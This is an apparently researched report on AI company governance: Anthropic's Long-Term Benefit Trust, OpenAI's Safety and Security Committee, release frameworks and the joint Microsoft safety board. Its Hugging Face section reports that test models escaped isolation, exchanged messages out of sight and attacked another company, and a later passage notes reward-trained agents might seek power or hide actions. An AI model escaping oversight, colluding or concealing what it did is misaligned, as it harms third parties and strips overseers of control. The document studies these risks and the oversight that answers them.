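*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs joined that month, as the planned share offering was about to put more pressure on Anthropic's unusual governance. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Of the four, he is probably the best equipped to question a technical claim, but none of them specializes in AI safety.

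The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, before national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the other three areas well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and it's hard to disagree given these appointments. This may not be a flaw, because the trustees' main job is to choose and judge directors, and Bernanke has more experience of running a powerful institution in a crisis than any alignment researcher. But the trustees will often depend on someone else to tell them that a safety test was badly designed. Their agreement with the company allows them to ask for help, but they need to know what to ask.

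Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, served as a trustee and then became an executive at Anthropic. His move raises a different concern, that a trustee who might want a job at the company later has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Anthropic presents the trustees' lack of equity as a guarantee of their independence, but it does not remove this incentive. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything wrong. A waiting period between leaving the Trust and joining the company would be an easy way to reduce the risk.

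The directors the Trust has chosen come mainly from business. Kreps ran the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, is now the lead independent director. Chris Liddell served in the first Trump White House after a career as a finance executive. Anthropic never said outright that the Trust had appointed Liddell, but loops worked it out by elimination. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026.

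Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Both hold Trust seats, so the trustees can remove either. Neither is an AI researcher, although Narasimhan has spent his career in an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them. The committee can stop a release only if the board has delegated that power to it.

### Can shareholders overrule the Trust?

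Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe" but didn't publish the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay first published on AI Lab Watch, argued that because outsiders didn't know how easily stockholders could overrule or abolish the Trust, Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Some readers worried that Amazon and Google might together own most of the stock needed for a supermajority.

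The designers reply that nobody gets a structure like this right the first time. Trustees choose their own successors, so without a failsafe a bad group could stay in charge indefinitely. Morley and colleagues describe two other ways to make major changes. The trustees could agree on them with the stockholders or, until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. The supermajority needed to act without the trustees was to grow as the company learned from experience and its technology became more powerful.

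This is a good argument for having some failsafe, but it doesn't answer the charge. Stockholders can use the same provision against incompetent trustees and against trustees who are right but unpopular. How well the Trust is protected depends on how many votes are required and who holds them.

The majority required to override the Trust appears to have risen, as promised. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the threshold before November 2025 as 75% of the voting power, on one of two alternative routes. Later reports put it at 85%, which would let holders of just over 15% of the votes block an override, rather than just over 25%. According to loops, the charter had no provision by September 2026 for other shareholders to override the Trust. loops concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement and called on Anthropic to publish it. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic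 filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement along with its prospectus.

Those percentages predate the offering, which changed who the relevant voters are. Amazon and Google now hold mainly Class N stock, which has no vote on general matters, so the old worry about them is much weaker. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

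Class E is therefore more important than the phrase "limited matters" might suggest. According to Popular AI, employees vote on specified protections, which seems to be how they would take part in a decision to overrule the trustees. Employees have no financial stake in their Class E shares and lose them if they join a competitor.

If four directors dismissed Amodei, Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave. OpenAI's employees, who had no vote on who ran the company, got their way by threatening to move to Microsoft. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could also stay and vote with the founders to take away the trustees' powers. Staying would be the better way to fight, since anyone who left for a rival would lose their vote. The rule would at least replace a rush of signatures with a formal procedure, which might give the trustees time to make their case to the staff, though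 they would need to make it far better than OpenAI's directors did.

The Trust is therefore much better protected against outside investors than against Anthropic's own people. Anthropic may well have wanted this, since the prospectus, as quoted by KSL, calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, and supervising executives is a large part of a board's job. If the founders and most of the staff are wrong about a danger, the trustees can act first but may then be overruled.

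The trustees still have some power. They have filled four board seats, and the directors they chose have enough votes to dismiss a chief executive when all four seats are occupied and those directors agree. Only a coalition could overrule the trustees. The possibility of dismissal gives a chief executive a reason to listen to them, even if they never use that power.

The trustees are not publicly known to have used this power against management's wishes. There is no known example of them removing a director or getting the board to impose a decision that Anthropic's leaders opposed. Kreps's seat was still empty when Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power, so only three of the six sitting directors were the Trust's choices during the biggest change to the company's governance since 2023. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, and they may have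 supported the founders' plan anyway, but a group determined to keep its majority would probably have filled the seat sooner.

The founders' control ends with their Class F share, which disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, but the prospectus allows for it passing to someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions in that case.

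When the founders' share ends, the board will also become staggered, with directors in three groups serving three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can then remove a director only for cause. Unless the charter makes an exception for Class T, the trustees could lose the ability to replace their directors without cause just as the founders give up control.

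## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: stopping a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the release of a model. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors but don't have this power. The SSC is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company. Its chair has testified that it formally requested a delay twice. The committee began in 2024 as an advisory body, with Sam Altman among its members.

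### From recommendations to a veto

OpenAI's board set up the committee on May 28, 2024. Earlier that month Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led research on controlling future AI systems, had left, and Leike had accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board, with the first set due in 90 days. Its members were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman.

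Directors sat on the committee, but their role on it was advisory because the board could ignore its recommendations. Altman's membership weakened the committee further, because much of the work it had to judge was his own. Fortune (2024) suggested that his role could attract scrutiny after Leike's criticism.

Two new directors, Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter, joined the committee that summer. Nakasone is a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and, according to OpenAI, works mainly on AI safety and the robustness of AI models.

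In September 2024 Kolter became chair, Altman left the committee, and the board gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The board recorded this authority in a written consent dated September 15, which OpenAI has not published. The committee now had a formal power, but the board could presumably have withdrawn it the same way, without asking anyone outside OpenAI.

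OpenAI's restructuring changed that. In December 2024 the company proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run itself, while the nonprofit became a charity working on health care, education and science. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object to the plan. In October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for commitments called the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, puts the number of commitments at 20.

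The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI lets the committee require safety measures, which can go as far as stopping a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. This matters because OpenAI's management normally uses the company's safety framework to decide whether a model is safe enough. Without the clause, management could argue that a model that had passed its tests was outside the committee's authority.

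The memorandum also required the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. California gets a copy of the contract and of any material amendment. The Foundation must tell California before materially changing the committee's authority, but it doesn't need the state's permission. Abolishing the committee's power to halt releases would still break the memorandum, which promises that the committee will keep that power.

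The agreements also require OpenAI's directors and the committee to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. An ordinary PBC board, by contrast, balances shareholders' returns against the company's public benefit. OpenAI's directors therefore follow the company's charter when they vote to hold back a profitable model on safety grounds, and would break it by voting to release the model for the revenue, though that motive would be hard to prove.

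### Two boards with mostly the same members

The committee's power depends on the Foundation's control of the company. The Foundation's special Class N shares give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell major assets or create new kinds of shares that vote on directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

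Other shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so removing a director against its wishes would have required the holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to vote together. Investors could conceivably remove a few directors who seemed too cautious, but the Foundation would choose their replacements.

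The main weakness of this structure is that the Foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. The Foundation's board has had 11 members since September 2026, and nine of them are also directors of the company. Only Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sit on the Foundation's board alone. For the Foundation to replace some of the company's directors, those two would need four more votes for a majority, all from people who sit on the company's board themselves.

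This overlap also makes Altman's job safer. He is the only employee among the company's nine directors, and under the two-thirds rule OpenAI adopted in October 2025, six of the other eight would have to approve his dismissal. The Foundation could first replace reluctant directors, but those directors and their colleagues also hold most of the votes on that decision.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Some directors have more direct reasons to want OpenAI to do well. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, chairs both boards and runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

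The Foundation also gains from fast growth. Its stake was worth nearly $200 billion in 2026, and it will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement raised the concern that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The agreements forbid the committee from considering the money, but its members presumably know that the Foundation's charitable budget depends on it.

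Kolter's position is meant to offset some of these pressures. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all board and committee meetings. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it gives them about safety and security. Kolter has this access under commitments to two states, whereas most board observers rely on a private contract.

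However, Kolter's right covers only what reaches the company's board. If managers don't tell the board about a failed safety test, he would have to find out some other way. The overlap between the boards helps here, because everyone on the committee except Kolter and Christiano must also be a director of the company, with a director's right to examine its records.

The memorandum doesn't guarantee that Kolter will remain chair. It named him as chair at the time of the restructuring, but it requires only that the chair sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The Foundation's board could give the job to Christiano or to a new director.

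### Who can enforce the agreements

If the company released a model over the committee's objection, the Foundation could sue under its contract with the company or start replacing directors. Nine people sit on both boards, so the Foundation might do neither, and the attorneys general would then have to intervene.

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". According to Not For Private Gain, both states could intervene if, for commercial reasons, the committee failed to halt a dangerous release. The memorandum gives no such right to OpenAI's employees, customers or members of the public.

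The memorandum also requires senior people from the company to be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation board's committees to be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its Class N rights. California can hire experts to examine such a plan at the Foundation's expense.

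These rights are better suited to a slow corporate deal than to a disputed launch. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to notify the state before releasing a model and sets no penalty for a breach. A court could still order OpenAI to comply, but the model would probably already be in use unless the state heard about the dispute early and acted quickly.

### Two formal requests for delay

When OpenAI restructured, the California Attorney General promised that the concessions would ensure the company prioritized safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

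The following May, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter said under oath that the committee had repeatedly affected when models came out. His testimony is better evidence of a power in use than anything publicly known about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones, because they suggest that OpenAI waits for the committee's review before launching a model.

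In the published extracts of his testimony, he didn't identify the models or the dates, so the two requests may have come before the restructuring. His description would fit either a three-day pause to finish a report or a three-month pause to rebuild a safeguard. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has made only requests that were easy to grant. The committee is not known to have halted a release outright or overruled a result that met the company's thresholds.

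Taylor's testimony at the same trial was less encouraging. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see oversight as the nonprofit's job. That may read too much into an answer about research staff. Still, Taylor, who chairs both boards, didn't use this obvious opportunity to mention the committee that can stop a release.

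### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still in testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

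OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, staff noticed that agents meant to be separate were exchanging messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and restarted the tests three days later.

These were safety decisions, and the committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release. But the power to halt a release couldn't have prevented the damage, because the models did it before OpenAI had released them. To prevent the attack, the committee would have had to hear about the warning signs in May or June and require the company to stop or isolate the tests. Its authority to require safety measures seems broad enough for that. However, the memorandum doesn't expressly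 require the company to report such incidents to the committee, only to share what the company's board receives with the committee's chair.

Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures or whether it played a part in any of these decisions. The committee may have known and let the tests continue, which would have been a serious mistake, or it may have lacked the information it needed to use its veto. The second seems more likely, given how poorly OpenAI's own staff understood what was happening, but there isn't enough evidence to be confident.

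Only a little more is known about what came afterwards. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kolter had still made no public comment by September 10, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. His silence doesn't show that he was inactive, since directors have to keep sensitive matters confidential.

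The committee faced another difficult case in August, when OpenAI decided that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused some training and testing until it could meet stricter security requirements. The framework didn't yet specify safeguards for a model at this level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising them, but gave it credit for slowing down and promising to update the framework.

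OpenAI released Astra in early September. As 凤凰网 noted, the committee had the final say, so it presumably allowed the release. The power to look beyond the company's thresholds should be most useful in a case like this, where the existing rules gave little guidance. But no known public account describes what the committee asked for, what it saw, or whether it considered holding the model back.

By mid-November California had sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court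 has tested these claims yet.

The state sued under unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so the case doesn't directly test the restructuring agreements. But it suggests they haven't given the state a clear picture of what happens inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, even subpoenas produced mostly public material and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, the quarterly meetings probably weren't very informative.

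### Staff, scope and unpublished documents

Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that part-time directors couldn't realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees by themselves. It wanted the committee to have full-time staff and expert consultants. Ten months later, it found no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone for this work. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to run its grants and operations, and still had no chief executive.

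Like the SSC, the audit committee of a listed company consists of part-time directors, but it can rely on an outside auditor who checks the accounts and reports to it. The SSC has no publicly known equivalent. Outside assessors might eventually fill that role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organizations would start examining its models and safeguards from inside the company. They would help the committee most if they reported to it as well as to management.

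The Foundation may already have the power to fix the staffing problem. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, any staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This comes close to control over a budget, and it makes the lack of known staff harder to excuse. If Kolter wanted ten engineers to check the company's test results, he would need to persuade the Foundation's board, not Altman. But nine members of that board are also responsible for the company, which would have to supply the engineers.

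The memorandum requires the company to provide what the Foundation asks for. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that graded the company a year after the restructuring, overstates the memorandum's terms when it claims that they require the Foundation to staff the committee properly. If the Foundation hasn't asked, the company may not have broken a promise, and the fault lies with the Foundation's directors.

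The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on what OpenAI's employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. They denied leaking information about a new model design to the press and said their work with outsiders was within the mandates of their jobs. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. But two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and if others like them become more cautious, the committee will probably hear less.

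The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear. The approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", and the rule against considering shareholders' interests applies to the same subjects, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it thinks they include. A release decision clearly counts, and the decision to restart a test after a security failure should too, since the memorandum mentions model development. It is less clear whether the committee had a right to review OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to clarify this. Management could read the phrase narrowly, call such a contract ordinary business and keep it from the committee.

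The written consent of September 2024 and the later contract between the Foundation and the company could settle much of this, but OpenAI has published neither, despite requests from Not For Private Gain. A company can normally publish a description of a committee's powers even if it has good reasons to withhold some details, such as security procedures. California is entitled to the contract, so it can check whether OpenAI has kept its promise, but the public can't check whether the text is as strong as the memorandum suggests.

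### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and he was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. OpenAI's committee now has two specialists in AI safety, while Anthropic's Trust had none in October 2026.

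He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models, but will take no part in its work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. This reduces the conflict of interest, but it also removes one of the government's best-known experts from those evaluations.

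Christiano (2026) explained his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective judgments, not the output of a precise model. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

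Part of his concern is that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and AI could advance faster than people can make it safe. He also worries that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for results. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power or hide what it has done to get more reward, and he thinks recent incidents have shown that this risk is more than theoretical.

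Christiano wrote that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". A developer can strengthen its safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence and help set common standards without waiting for a law. He said that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the other committee members, the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking these issues seriously.

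The appointment also met a deadline in the restructuring agreements, which gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who didn't sit on the company's board. Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as the bare minimum and as looking like a public relations move during the uproar over Hugging Face. The timing was convenient, but a company looking only for good publicity would be unlikely to choose someone who promptly announced that the company was not on track. California's lawsuit later quoted a warning from the same statement about losing control of AI.

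Christiano should make the committee harder to mislead, because he knows how the company trains its models and can probably recognize a weak safety test without help. He doesn't solve the staffing problem, since he is another part-time member with another job. He also may not be free to tell the public what he learns. In his statement he asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way, because OpenAI has released so little about the committee's work.

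### The annual report and the planned share offering

The restructuring agreements require the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission, although Delaware's rules for PBCs don't require public reports. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the first report should have been due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance that September, and none appears to have come out by early December.

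A useful report would state when the committee had delayed a release, how many people work for it, and when it learned about the Hugging Face attack and the failures that preceded it. Not For Private Gain asked for all of this, with specific figures so that outsiders could track changes from year to year. The memorandum requires only "fully public reports" that demonstrate progress and doesn't mention the committee, so OpenAI could probably comply by publishing a document mostly about its products and the Foundation's grants.

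OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may matter more. The company filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief reportedly told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A share offering would not automatically end the Foundation's control, which comes from its Class N shares rather than the size of its stake. The company would need the Foundation's approval to give new investors a vote on directors, except with some shares issued in acquisitions. The Foundation would have to notify California before agreeing to weaker Class N rights. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contract would also survive an offering, since the memorandum doesn't specifically address this.

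Investors could still gain some influence as the Foundation's stake shrinks. A funding round in March 2026 may have reduced it from 26% to about 22%. At that level, a two-thirds vote to remove directors would need about 86% of the other shares, down from 90%. Selling more shares to the public would lower that percentage further.

Going public could also lead OpenAI to release some of the missing documents. A prospectus has to describe who controls the company, and Anthropic filed its trust agreement with its prospectus. If OpenAI files the committee's contract, the public will be able to read which decisions need the committee's approval.

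## Release decisions made by management at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but most of the work of deciding whether a model is ready happens below the board. Employees test the model, an internal group reviews the results, and an executive decides. Other frontier developers work similarly, under published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists plans for internal and external oversight among the policies' shared features. The companies differ in who, besides the chief executive, must agree to a release.

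### A model's path through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's release process. It covers three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger. For example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

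Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might reach the High threshold in biology. Employees first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because a skilled attacker might find a way around the refusals. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for further testing, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

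If the model has reached High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. Staff write a second report on how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, which safeguard should block each route, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the release, stronger safeguards or a more limited launch, or ask for more evidence.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates. That person makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. They don't have to wait for the group, because under the framework it has no ability to "filibuster". The SSC can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

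The chief executive also makes management's final decision on changes to the framework. The group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same decision process as a release. One clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but management decides whether it has met them.

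The group's advice still has some influence. OpenAI has to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. If Altman released a model against the group's advice, the SSC could obtain the record and many of his staff could find out. That would make it uncomfortable for him to overrule the group, but it wouldn't prevent him from doing so.

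### Astra and the unfinished rules

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows how much management can decide when the framework gives no further guidance. Within days of getting new test results, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability. By September 1 it had enough evidence to designate Astra as its first Critical model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

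Under the framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" of a model at this level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any, but it halted only part of the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, during which staff strengthened the research environment. On August 18, many Astra tasks were still on hold, while others had resumed under stricter security. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28.

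OpenAI could reasonably argue that the new security requirements were the missing safeguards, so work that met them could go ahead. But management had written those requirements in the previous few weeks, and it also interpreted the rule and judged whether the company had complied.

Still, the pause was expensive, and there is no public sign that a director forced OpenAI to choose it. Critics of management-run safety processes should give the company credit for that, although it paused only after the Hugging Face attack.

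OpenAI also gave some of its staff a new power to stop work. Automated monitors watch the training and testing of its most capable models when those models use tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, and they don't need to write to the Safety Advisory Group or persuade Altman first. This power covers the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, but it isn't a veto over releases. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

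The Safety Advisory Group depends on the staff who produce its evidence, and there has been a dispute about them too. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said its leaders for these subjects all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

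Whether anyone still looks at all the risks together matters more than whether the change amounts to disbanding the team. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at working alone for long periods might be dangerous because it can do both. Jain can notice this if the separate leaders tell her enough.

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The April 2025 version was still in force when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed it in September. That version predates the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the SSC's current veto.

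The new rules may apply much earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company said it was working on a framework to codify this. If management has to approve training runs as well as releases, the question of who can overrule it will arise at both stages.

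### The narrower framework of May 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers much of the same material as the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

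Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. That is a fair description of what OpenAI promises to do, but the newer framework covers more risks. It includes any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than thousands of casualties. It also covers harmful manipulation and people's loss of control over AI, which are not among the older framework's three main categories.

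The obligations are weaker, however:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the highest danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No equivalent rule |
| Release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No release if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are adequate | Its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting the risk |
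| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new AI agents and models at the Critical level | Covers some, for the risk that they escape oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it when it judges it necessary and feasible | OpenAI may seek outside input |

The difference matters because California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, which was written for regulators and contains the looser promises. The stricter promises are mostly in the document that OpenAI describes as its own approach. A company that faces penalties for breaking its published promises has a reason to promise less. As a result, the law currently does little to turn the Safety Advisory Group's advice into a formal power.

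The newer framework doesn't appear to have changed much since. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only changes to the layout and links when OpenAI updated the framework's web page in September.

### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

Before OpenAI had either framework, it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. This was a review body with members from both companies, not a board of directors. It was supposed to check new models for serious risks and approve them before release. A shared check made sense because Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its own products. The companies don't appear to have published the board's voting rules, full membership or any procedure for settling disagreements.

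A former OpenAI researcher's account suggests that the requirement for approval was not always enforced. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Kevin Roose, The New York Times, 2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Kokotajlo had heard that it contained the unreleased GPT-4 and that Microsoft hadn't obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out.

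Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later conceded that some of the results had come from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though the board approved them afterwards. Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, but Microsoft's correction confirmed the main part of it, and the company had no obvious reason to admit to a lapse that hadn't occurred.

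OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI* (Keach Hagey, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for evidence and found that only one had been approved. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman mentioned the Indian test during the six-hour meeting. An outside director learned of it from an employee in the hallway on the way out.

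A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said the model didn't need the safety board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

Ilya Sutskever's memo repeated this complaint secondhand. Murati's evidence is much stronger because she heard Altman's statement herself and then checked it with the person he cited. Altman could still have made an honest mistake. He has denied trying to deceive the directors, and a busy chief executive could misremember which of three features had been reviewed. The two episodes together make that explanation less convincing, but they don't rule it out.

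Altman's intentions matter little in judging the joint safety board, because a release veto works only if people submit their models for review and someone notices when they don't. Microsoft tested a model before the review, and OpenAI's directors learned of it by accident. It seems that the safety board's approval was required but nobody was ready to stop the launch if a team skipped it. The Preparedness Framework of 2025 gives the joint safety board no role in OpenAI's release decisions.

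### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to carry out the company's safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, requires this officer to approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. The officer also interprets the policy, reviews major contracts against it, handles reports of violations, and monitors whether there are enough resources to carry it out.

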